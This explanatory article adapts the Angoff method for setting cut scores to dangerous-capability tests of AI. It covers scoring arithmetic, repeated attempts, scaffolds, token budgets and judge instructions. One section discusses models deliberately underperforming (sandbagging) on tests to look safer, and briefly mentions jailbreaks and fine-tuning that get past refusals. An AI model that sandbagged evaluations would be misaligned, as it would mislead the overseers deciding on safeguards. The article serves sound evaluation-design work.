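# The Angoff method for setting cut scores on dangerous-capability tests of AI

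## What the Angoff method is and why it might be used on AI

The Angoff method uses expert judgment to set the pass mark of a test. For each question, a panel of experts estimates how likely a candidate who only just deserves to pass would be to answer correctly. The estimates add up to the score that such a candidate should get on average, and that total becomes the pass mark. William Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the United States, published the idea in 1971. It is now among the most common ways of setting pass marks in education, medicine and professional licensing.

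AI companies have a similar problem. They test their models for dangerous abilities and have promised to add safeguards when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Somebody has to decide which test score counts as capable enough.

### Capability thresholds and test scores

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the testing works at Google DeepMind. Researchers assemble a suite of tasks that represent what a misuser would need from a model, such as help with a cyberattack, and try to get the model to score highly. Such a suite is a danger test. Its results are evidence of whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, usually described in words, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies'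 policies, notes that most of them use test results to check whether a model has reached such thresholds. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the arrangement as "if-then": if a model crosses the threshold, the developer must show that its safeguards make release or further training acceptable.

The difficulty is deciding whether the "if" condition has been met. Meta's framework, for example, lists as one worrying ability completing complex capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in breaking into computer systems) "at the level of a professional cyber expert". Suppose a test has 40 such challenges and a new model solves 23. The professional level might be 15, 23 or 35, and the framework's wording doesn't settle which.

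Most companies left this open in 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on the criterion for quantitative risk thresholds. Their frameworks used phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning a real increase in what a person can do with the model's help, without specifying how large the increase must be. OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement was a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This threshold is quantitative, but it describes the pace of research at a company, so anyone who tests a model on a set of research tasks still has to work out which score would correspond to that pace.

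The same gap appears in reports on single models. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman examined OpenAI's report on its 2025 model o3. OpenAI judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have crossed its threshold for high risk. It reported four biology tests. o3 did well on the first and matched or substantially beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it reached its judgment from those scores, or which scores would have changed it. Stein-Perlman thought the results pointed to dangerous abilities, or at least came nowhere near ruling them out. Outsiders had little means of deciding who was right, because there was no agreed score to compare the results against.

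In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts generally agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what should justify any particular threshold. Shah and colleagues write that Google DeepMind maps its thresholds to a "concrete, measurable score" on its dangerous-capability tests. The Angoff method is one way to choose that score.

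### Angoff's paragraph and its footnote

Angoff's *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984) is a reprint of a chapter from the 1971 edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. According to Chapman's *Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education* (2014), the whole description of the method takes up no more than nine sentences of the 93-page chapter.

In the main text, Angoff proposed that a judge (an expert on the panel) keep a "minimally acceptable person" in mind and decide, yes or no, whether that person could answer each item (a question or task) correctly. Each yes counts as one point, and the total is the pass mark. Angoff added that a panel could do this without anyone sitting the test, and could later compare the pass mark with real candidates' results "if desired".

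In the footnote, Angoff offered what he considered a slight variation, in which the judge states the *probability* that the minimally acceptable person would answer the item correctly. To make this easier, he suggested that the judge think of a number of such people and estimate what proportion of them would succeed. This percentage version became more popular than the yes/no version in the main text. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, observes that many people take it for the original method, and that judges are now usually asked to picture 100 candidates who just barely meet the standard. Researchers have since added other versions, including one for items that earn partial credit.

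According to Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Angoff attributed the idea for the method to Ledyard Tucker, a specialist in the statistics of testing who also worked at ETS.

Michael Zieky once asked Angoff whether judges should decide what the person "could" answer or "would" answer, and by Chapman's account Angoff replied that it did not matter very much. The distinction matters a good deal for AI, since a model may be able to do a task that it would refuse.

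Later writers replaced the "minimally acceptable person" with the borderline candidate, an imagined test-taker who just meets the standard. Zieky and Perie place this candidate at the point where the best performer who deserves to fail is indistinguishable from the worst performer who deserves to pass. Chapman objects that the word "borderline" leads judges to picture the weaker students they have taught and guess how those students would do. Chapman prefers the older term because one can define a minimally acceptable doctor by listing what the doctor must know. On a danger test, the borderline candidate is a just-dangerous model, an AI model just capable enough to count as dangerous. Judges have no experience of teaching such models, so they rely on a written description of what the model can do, which is close to the approach Chapman favors.

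### The calculation

A judge's estimate for one item is an Angoff rating. The panel's result is the cut score, the test score at which the decision changes. To get it, add up each judge's ratings over all the items, then average the totals over the judges. If there are J judges, and pᵢⱼ is the rating that judge j gives to item i, then

cut score = (1/J) × Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

Suppose a test has three items, and a judge thinks the borderline candidate has a probability of 0.8 of succeeding on the first, 0.5 on the second and 0.2 on the third. The judge's cut score is the sum, 1.5 out of 3. If a second judge gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of 1.8, the panel's cut score is the average of the two totals, 1.65. The score from one sitting is a whole number, so in practice a candidate needs two correct answers to reach the cut score. If the first judge had used the yes/no version, they would presumably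 have answered yes for the first item and no for the third, and would have had to choose one or the other for the second, giving a total of either 1 or 2.

The ratings can be added because a candidate's expected score on a right-or-wrong item is the probability of getting it right, and the expected score on the whole test is the sum of the expected scores on its items. This holds even if success on one item is correlated with success on another, because correlation affects the spread of scores but not their average.

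Because scores scatter, a borderline candidate has about an even chance of passing when the cut score is that candidate's expected score, as Zieky and Perie point out. In the three-item example, if the first judge is right and the candidate tries each item once with independent chances, the candidate has a 50% chance of getting the two or more items right needed to pass. An exam board can accept this because a borderline candidate is by definition someone it could reasonably pass or fail. On a danger test, it means that a model exactly at the threshold has about an even chance of being classed as safe on a single run through the items.

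### What a high cut score means on a danger test

On a licensing exam, candidates want to reach the cut score, and reaching it earns them permission to do something. If the cut score is too high, some competent people fail, and if it is too low, some incompetent people pass. Zieky and Perie point out that one of these errors can be much worse than the other. Licensing an airline pilot who deserved to fail, for example, does more harm than failing one who deserved to pass. They advise setting the cut score to reduce the more harmful error, which for pilots means raising it.

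A model that reaches the cut score on a danger test needs stronger safeguards. If the cut score is too high, a dangerous model can score below it, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability being tested and release it with ordinary protections. A cut score that is too low leads the developer to restrict a harmless model, which takes money and time and hinders legitimate users. The developer can later lift an unnecessary restriction, but some of the harms at issue, such as the release of a biological weapon, could be irreversible. By Zieky and Perie's rule, caution on a danger test therefore means lowering the cut score.

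This runs against the habits of anyone who has sat on an exam panel. A judge who wants to be strict with trainee doctors gives high ratings, because they raise the pass mark. The same habit makes a judge lenient on a danger test, where high ratings imply that a model must succeed on nearly every item before it counts as dangerous. Suppose the first judge in the example had tried to be rigorous by giving 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 instead of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The cut score would have risen from 1.5 to 2.2, and a model that solved two of the three items would have counted as safe instead of dangerous.

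Zieky and Perie also remark that a cut score is unnecessary if one of the two errors does no harm. If strong AI safeguards cost nothing, developers could put them on every model. Dangerous-capability tests need cut scores because these safeguards are expensive and going without them may be catastrophic.

### Why it might suit AI

The method's main attraction is that it needs no test-takers, only the test items, judges and a description of the threshold. Zieky and Perie describe alternatives that do need test-takers, such as the borderline group method, in which judges pick out real candidates they consider borderline and the group's median score becomes the cut score. They regard the use of real people as an advantage, and for school exams it probably is. For danger tests, however, this method would require a collection of models that experts already agree are just barely dangerous, and the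 purpose of the tests is to have safeguards ready by the time the first such model arrives.

An Angoff panel can set a cut score before anyone knows how the next model scores. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues for agreeing on the threshold while the test is being designed, so that nobody debates it once the results are in. Its example of a threshold is a model that can write malicious code and move through a company's network with a "high probability" of evading standard security products. A panel could turn "high probability" into a number at the design stage, when no product launch depends on the answer.

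Accountability is another argument for using the Angoff method. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally thought that AI companies should not set thresholds alone, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below the thresholds. An Angoff panel can include outsiders, and it produces a table of each judge's rating for each item. A critic who thinks the cut score is too high can point to the items on which the judges expected too much of a just-dangerous model.

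There are other ways to turn scores into decisions. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and finding the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. This measures how capable the model is, but someone must still decide what level of difficulty is dangerous, which is the same kind of judgment the Angoff method requires.

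The Angoff method cannot repair a badly chosen threshold, because the panel will translate it into a precise cut score that is also in the wrong place. Ricker distinguishes setting a standard, which is making policy, from setting a cut score, which puts the policy into numbers. People often confuse the two, but Angoff panels do only the second. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that standards for AI are poorly set. American aviation rules state directly how much risk is acceptable: failures that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, without stating how likely or how severe the harm would be, and this makes their safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

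The ratings are also open to doubt, even on ordinary exams. Zieky and Perie think judgments about hypothetical candidates need a "reality check" against the scores of real ones, and that the people in charge should be ready to set the cut score another way if the two don't match.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a laboratory, government institute or research paper using Angoff ratings to set an AI threshold. The evidence on how the method would perform so far has to come from exams for humans, and from studies in which experts rated AI systems on test questions or predicted their results.

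## Defining an AI model's probability of success on a task

On a human exam, an Angoff rating of 30% means that 30 out of 100 borderline candidates would answer correctly. Each candidate takes the exam once, alone, under known rules. An AI model can attempt a task hundreds of times, with different tools and more or less help from its testers, so its probability of success depends on choices that exam boards rarely have to consider.

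### Four meanings of a 30% chance

Suppose one task on a danger test is to break into a practice web server, and a judge gives a just-dangerous model a 30% chance. The judge might mean that one such model, starting afresh each time, would succeed on 30 of 100 attempts. The attempts can differ because language models choose their words partly at random, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same models ten times on 500 programming tasks and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. The scores still varied with random word choice switched off, because the computers running the models also introduce small variations.

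The judge might instead picture 100 different models that are all only just dangerous, 30 of which would break in. This is the closest match to the human version. Models differ in their strengths much as people do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models do better than their predecessors overall but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

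The 30% could also be the share of setups in which the model succeeds. On a task like this, a model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Testers also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, or getting the model's best performance. Perhaps three in ten competent teams would get the model to break in, while the other seven would report that it can't.

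The number might instead describe the judge's own uncertainty. For example, a judge may be sure that just-dangerous models either nearly always manage such a break-in or never do, think the first possibility is 30% likely, and write down 30%.

The same cut score can have very different results under these readings. Suppose the test has 40 similar tasks and the panel rates each at 30%, for a cut score of 12. If 30% is the success rate on each attempt, a just-dangerous model that tries each task once will usually score between 9 and 15. If 30% instead expresses a doubt that applies equally to all 40 tasks, the model will score either near 40 or near 0, and 12 is only the weighted average of the two. If the just-dangerous model would in fact score near 0, a model that solves eight tasks is past the danger threshold but still counts as safe.

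Differences between setups need separate treatment, because they don't average out. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, start from the classical theory of human tests, which treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error:

observed score = true score + error

The error in an exam score averages zero and doesn't depend on ability, so a longer exam gives a more accurate result. Jo and Wilson argue that AI scores need extra terms for the wording of the task, the model's settings and the surrounding context, each of which can push scores consistently in one direction. For example, a scaffold that handles files badly will lower a model's score on every task that involves files, so adding more of these tasks won't remove the error.

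A panel can avoid most of the ambiguity by fixing the setup and averaging over attempts and models. If qᵢₘ is the share of attempts at task i on which model m succeeds in that setup, the single-attempt rating for task i is the average of qᵢₘ over the just-dangerous models. (Ability curves fitted to real models' results estimate a similar quantity.) Judges can record their uncertainty about this average separately, as a range.

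### One attempt or several

Testers often give a model several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that this equals pᵏ when attempts are independent. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would then have a pass@10 of about 65% and a pass^10 of one in ten billion.

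The formulas apply to one model on one task, and they can give wrong results when p is an average. Suppose half of the just-dangerous models succeed on 20% of attempts and the other half never succeed, so the average success rate is 10% per attempt. Given ten attempts, the abler models succeed at least once about 89% of the time, but the others still never succeed. The average pass@10 is therefore about 45%, whereas putting the 10% average into the formula gives about 65%. The same arithmetic applies when a judge thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 20% or zero.

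Differences between tasks have the same effect. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, a programming model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the formulas would have given 88% and 0.5% for the last two figures. The real figures are much closer together, presumably because the model could solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. A panel therefore has to rate each task for the number of attempts the testers will allow. It can't set a cut score for single attempts and convert it afterwards into one for ten.

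Testers, for their part, can estimate pass@k without the formula for independent attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts, the estimate of its pass@5 is 84%.

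Developers have not settled on a value of k. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the values used for several published cyber results: 12 attempts for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 in the British and American governments' joint test of OpenAI's o1. The result can be seriously misleading if the panel and the testers use different values. For example, if every just-dangerous model has a 10% chance of success per attempt on each of 40 tasks, a panel that rates ten attempts will set a cut score of 26. If the developer then allows only one attempt per task, a just-dangerous model will score about 4 and look harmless.

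The right k depends on what someone misusing the model could do in practice. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks that leave the target unchanged from attacks that don't. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, so repeated attempts suit that case. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, so a single attempt is more suitable there. Requiring success on every attempt is rarely right for a danger test, because an attacker who needs only one break-in loses little from failures that nobody notices. That standard would suit a threat in which any failure exposes the attacker.

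### How much the setup changes the result

Changing the scaffold can halve a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI systems that carry out tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software engineering and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scored 46% in the first and 12% in the second.

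In another experiment, the choice of scaffold had almost no effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. All three scaffolds suited programming, while the leaderboard compared a specialist scaffold with a generalist one. An unsuitable scaffold may greatly reduce success, and the choice among suitable ones may matter much less. However, one of the models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so a tight limit on tokens could have made success rates differ too.

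A model can also have similar total scores in two scaffolds while solving different tasks in each. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the same Qwen model attempted 570 cases three times in each of two scaffolds, and a case counted as solved if at least two attempts succeeded. The model solved 75 cases only in the first scaffold and 59 only in the second. The totals differed by less than three percentage points, but the outcome differed on almost a quarter of the cases. Angoff judges rate one task at a time, so two judges who assume different scaffolds could disagree on many ratings and both be right.

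Naming the scaffold gives panelists something more definite to rate. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and found that they ranked pairings of model and scaffold very consistently, with reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They ranked the underlying models less consistently, with reliability between 0.15 and 0.84.

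The token budget matters most on long tasks, because a model may run out before it finishes. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual on their private cyber tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator.

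AISI also estimates how long a skilled person would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI used the lower limit in its regular tracking, even though it understates what models can do, because it wanted figures it could measure and compare across models. That reason is sensible for tracking progress, but on a danger test a low limit would lead to underestimates unless the panel rated the tasks with the same limit in mind and real misusers faced it too.

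McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured several of these effects in one scaffold. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. The table gives the average gain in percentage points from three changes: a larger token budget than evaluators typically use, permission to submit further answers, and dividing one large budget among ten separate attempts. (The budget gain for HealthBench is in that test's own points.)

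| Benchmark | Larger budget | Further answers | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

No single correction would work for every kind of task. Increasing the budget tenfold helped a great deal in mathematics, but a budget more than 600 times the usual one barely changed HealthBench scores. The programming tests already had large budgets, which may explain their small gains. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget across attempts, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

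More tokens don't always help in cybersecurity either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but a much larger budget would have made a negligible difference because the model seems to have used its tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that the most expensive runs on a test of defensive security were not necessarily the most successful. A judge who assumes that a bigger budget means a higher rating will sometimes be wrong.

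Prompts and further training also affect a model's success rate, and improving them can be cheap. Wei and colleagues began with an open-weight model that solved, on an average attempt, 58% of a set of hacking exercises for high school students. With less than $36 of computing, they raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%. The most effective method was to let the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again. Training the model on 33 of its own successful solutions also helped. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) raised a small model's single-attempt success rate on a harder set of challenges from 2.0% to 7.7%.

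### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model can fail a task it is able to do. It may refuse because its developer trained it to turn down harmful requests, or it may recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises testers to check for both before reading a low score as a lack of ability.

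If a model holds back on a dangerous-capability test, its observed success rate falls and it looks safer. Suppose the cut score is 12 and a model could solve 15 tasks if it tried. If it holds back on a third of those tasks, it scores 10 and counts as safe.

It is better for judges to assume that the model does its best, and for testers to show that it did. If judges instead lowered their ratings to allow for a model holding back, nobody could tell from the cut score how much they had lowered them. Testers can run a version of the model that rarely refuses, read the records of failed attempts, and look for odd patterns, such as failures on easy tasks but successes on similar, harder ones. If they still suspect that the model held back, they should treat its score as a minimum and not be reassured by a score just below the cut score.

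### The model as released or in a misuser's hands

The panel also has to decide whose use of the model it is rating. Computer scientists who rated AI on test questions for the OECD disagreed about which system to have in mind, so it would help if panel organizers settled this beforehand.

One option is to define the probability for the model as the public will get it, with its refusals and the company's filters in place. This reflects what an ordinary user would encounter, but it makes the threshold decision circular. A model that refuses every dangerous request would score zero, and the developer could conclude that it needs no safeguards, including the training that made it refuse.

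The other option is to rate what a determined misuser could get from the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this for tests of whether a model has the abilities needed for a serious attack. Its report describes "low-refusal models", which developers keep for testing and may train further in the dangerous skill. The reasoning is that even people with few resources can currently get around refusals through jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) or basic fine-tuning. This seems the better choice for the threshold decision.

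Choosing the setup requires a judgment about how determined the misuser is. The Forum suggests matching the elicitation effort to the resources of the people the developer is worried about. If the threshold concerns novices, the setup might include public tools and well-known jailbreaks. If the threshold concerns a government's hackers, or if anyone can download the model, the setup should also include fine-tuning. Misusers find better techniques after a model's release, so the Forum also advises allowing for such improvement. Some thresholds involve no misuser. For a threshold on a model's ability to speed up AI research, the natural setup is the best one the developer's staff could build.

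Results for the model as released are still useful for deciding later whether the safeguards work. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes developers testing a model before they add safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release. An Angoff cut score based on a misuser's setup applies to the first of these tests. Irregular likewise keeps jailbreak tests separate from its capability measurements.

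### What the rating instruction must fix

Before the judges begin, the organizers need to settle the following points with the people who will run the test:

- The number of attempts, and whether one success is enough.
- Who picks the successful attempt. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right, and counting only the first or last answer lowered success on most benchmarks. An attacker can see that a break-in has worked, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one is correct.
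- The scaffold and tools, including internet access. As *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* points out, a model with internet access may look up a known software flaw instead of discovering it, while a model without access works under conditions that real attackers don't face.
- The limits on tokens and time for each attempt, and whether the model learns that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points with such feedback and 9 without it.
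- Any fine-tuning, and on what material.
- Human help, from starting the program to giving hints or correcting mistakes.
- Whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

The instruction below is for a cyber test with 40 tasks. Its limits are examples, and a panel should choose limits that fit its own threshold. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average under a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks would cost about $4,000 per model.

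> Imagine 100 different AI models that each only just fit the attached description of a dangerous model. Each model uses the attached scaffold, which provides a command line, the listed hacking tools and internet access. It makes ten separate attempts at the task and remembers nothing between attempts. An attempt ends after 50 million tokens or 24 hours, whichever comes first. The testers have trained the models to comply with harmful requests and to use these tools, but have not shown them these tasks or the solutions. Assume every model does its best. A person starts each attempt and gives no further help. The model can submit any number of answers and sees the result of an automatic check on each one. A model succeeds if at least one of its ten attempts produces a correct answer. How many of the 100 models would succeed? Write a number from 0 to 100 and, next to it, the lowest and highest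 numbers you would find believable. Give your best estimate, and do not raise or lower it to be cautious, because the panel will decide separately how much caution to apply.

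## Choosing the question put to the judges

In the percentage version of the Angoff method, judges estimate how many of 100 just-dangerous models would succeed at a task. They could instead answer yes or no to whether a just-dangerous model would succeed at each task, or estimate how many points it would earn on a task with several stages. Two panels with the same beliefs about the model can set very different cut scores because they answered different questions.

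### Percentages

The percentage version, whose cut score is the average of the judges' totals, works for any test on which a model succeeds or fails at each item. On multiple-choice questions, the ratings have to include lucky guesses, since random guessing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right.

The main burden is on the judges' time. According to Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, the Angoff method and its variants take more staff time than any other way of setting a pass mark. Wyse (2018), in *Rounding in Angoff Ratings*, describes four panels that set cut scores for medical-imaging qualifications. Each had 9 to 12 judges, who spent half a day training and half a day rating 146 to 200 questions. A dangerous-capability test usually has fewer items, but each takes longer to understand. If a judge needs 15 minutes to study a hacking task and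 its solution, 40 tasks will take ten hours. *The Use of Subsets of Test Questions in an Angoff Standard-Setting Method* suggests that rating half the questions may be enough to get an equivalent cut score. This is more reassuring for an exam with 200 similar questions than for a dangerous-capability test with 40 varied tasks.

Judges usually give round numbers. Wyse's 42 judges could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, but about 91% of their ratings were multiples of 5. This rounding had little effect on the cut scores. Even when Wyse rounded every rating to the nearest 10, no panel's cut score moved by more than 0.01, on an ability scale where the four cut scores ranged from 0.64 to 1.66.

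Rounding could matter more on a danger test, where a just-dangerous model may have only a small chance on most tasks. Suppose there are 40 tasks and the right rating for each is 3%, which gives a cut score of 1.2. Judges who round to the nearest 10 will write 0% for every task and produce a cut score of 0, while judges who round to the nearest 5 will write 5% and produce a cut score of 2. A sensible rule would be to ask judges for single percentage points below 10% and above 90%, and let them round as they like in between.

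### Yes or no

The yes/no version was Angoff's first suggestion. Ricker recounts that Paula Nassif proposed it again in 1978, apparently without knowing Angoff had. The cut score is the judges' average number of yeses. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, give an example with six judges and 12 questions. In the final round the judges answered yes 58% of the time, so the cut score is 58% of 12, or about 7.

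The yes/no version is attractive because judges find it easier. Impara and Plake (1997), in *Standard-Setting*, compared it with the percentage version in two studies. The cut scores were essentially equal, and the judges were more comfortable saying yes or no than estimating percentages. Cizek and colleagues add that the yes/no ratings varied less and changed less from one round to the next.

This doesn't prove that the versions are interchangeable, for two reasons. The panel gave its yes/no ratings immediately after its percentage ratings, and Impara and Plake conceded that this might have contaminated the results. Judges who remember their earlier ratings have some idea of the total they are heading for. The judges also pictured a group of hypothetical students for the percentages, but one real borderline student they knew for the yes/no ratings. The extra stability may therefore have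 come from the familiar student and not from the simpler answer. Judges on a danger test couldn't get the same benefit unless they already knew a real model that was only just dangerous.

Chinn and Hertz (2002) avoided the contamination by using separate panels. Across two test forms, two groups of judges gave percentages and two others answered yes or no. The yes/no judges again found their task easy, while judges who gave percentages called theirs "difficult and subjective". But the yes/no cut scores were less stable between rounds, and data on real candidates' results affected them far more. Impara and Plake had reported the opposite on both points.

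Chinn and Hertz suggested that the disagreement might be due to their choice of judges, their instructions, and how much the judges discussed the process. With separate panels, some of the difference between the versions could also be a difference between the people. Yes/no ratings are still likely to fluctuate, because a judge who moves from 45% to 55% after seeing some data adds a tenth of a point to the cut score in the percentage version but a whole point in the yes/no version. If many items are near 50%, small changes of mind will produce large changes in the total.

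### The bias in yes/no ratings

With yes/no ratings, consistent judges say yes when they think the model is more likely than not to succeed at a task, and no otherwise. Suppose a test has 20 tasks and a just-dangerous model has a 30% chance of succeeding at each. Percentage ratings give a cut score of 6, the model's average score. Yes/no ratings give a cut score of 0, because the right answer for every task is no. If the chance is 70%, percentage ratings give 14 and yes/no ratings give 20.

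Both yes/no results are useless. With a cut score of 0, even a model that solves nothing counts as dangerous. A cut score of 20 requires a model to solve every task, which a just-dangerous model with an independent 70% chance on each task would do less than once in a thousand tests.

Wyse treats a yes/no rating as a proportion rounded to 0 or 1. In simulations by Wyse and Mark Reckase, based on a US national school test, rounding to the nearest 0.05 caused little bias, but rounding to 0 or 1 could cause a lot. Reckase and Luz Bay had found much the same, and that the size of the bias depended on where the cut score lay and how the items were distributed.

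The mix of easy and hard items may explain why Impara and Plake found no difference. If half of the 20 tasks have a 30% chance of being solved and the other half have a 70% chance, percentage ratings give 3 + 7 = 10 and yes/no ratings give 0 + 10 = 10, because the errors on the two halves cancel. School tests usually include both easy and hard questions, so some canceling is likely.

When judges answer yes or no instead of estimating a probability, their rounding errors cancel out much less on hard agentic tasks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long series of actions. A task with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has only a 33% chance overall, so a judge would round it down to a no, which counts as zero. If most tasks on a danger test are like this, nearly all the errors will push the cut score down. Some judges may make the opposite mistake and answer yes because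 each step looks likely, or because they think the question is whether the model *could* succeed. The total then depends on each judge's private idea of what counts as a yes, and the organizers can't recover the probabilities from it.

Averaging over more judges doesn't help either. Suppose that on each of the 20 tasks with a true chance of 30%, one judge in six overestimates that chance enough to say yes. The cut score will be about 3. If better training then brings everyone's estimate close to 30%, hardly anybody will say yes and the cut score will fall toward 0, so making the judges more accurate will have made the cut score worse.

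Allowing more attempts can also change the two cut scores by very different amounts. If every just-dangerous model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts is 51%. A second attempt raises the percentage cut score from 6 to 10.2, and the yes/no cut score from 0 to 20.

The yes/no version loses little on tasks that nearly all just-dangerous models solve or nearly all fail. Recording a 2% rating as "no" or a 98% rating as "yes" changes it by only 2 percentage points. A single model may well solve a given task nearly always or almost never, but the rating is an average over many possible just-dangerous models. If half of them always solve a task and the other half never do, the right rating is 50%, and either answer is off by 50 points.

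### Points and milestones

For tasks that earn partial credit, judges use the extended version and estimate how many points the borderline candidate would get on each one. The organizers add up each judge's estimates and average the totals across judges, as before. In another example from Cizek and colleagues, six judges rate eight written tasks on a scale from 1 to 4. Their final ratings average 2.69 points per task, so the cut score is about 21 of the 32 points. Adding the yes/no total for the 12 questions mentioned earlier gives a cut score of about 28 out of 44 for the whole test.

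The judges in that example give whole numbers, which can bring the rounding problem back. If a borderline candidate would average 1.4 points on every task, consistent judges will all write 1. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) describes a variant called mean estimation, in which judges estimate the average score of a group of barely competent candidates. This avoids the problem because an average can be a fraction. For items worth one point, mean estimation is the same as the percentage version.

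On an AI test, judges can get to the average by giving a probability for each milestone. Take a simulated attack worth four points, one for each stage the model completes in order:

| Milestone | Chance of reaching it from the start | Chance if the model reached the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerable computer | 90% | 90% |
| Log in to it | 60% | 67% |
| Move to a second computer | 30% | 50% |
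| Copy the protected file | 10% | 33% |

The expected score is the sum of the chances of reaching each milestone from the start of the task, 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.9 points. If the test gave credit only for copying the file, the percentage rating would be 10% and the yes/no rating would be "no". Milestones therefore also give the panel more to rate on a task that just-dangerous models rarely finish.

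Organizers have to tell judges which kind of chance to estimate. Many people will find it easier to think about one stage at a time, as in the last column, but those numbers add up to 2.4, which is too high. Organizers need to multiply them along the chain before adding them. For example, 90% × 67% gives the 60% chance of logging in.

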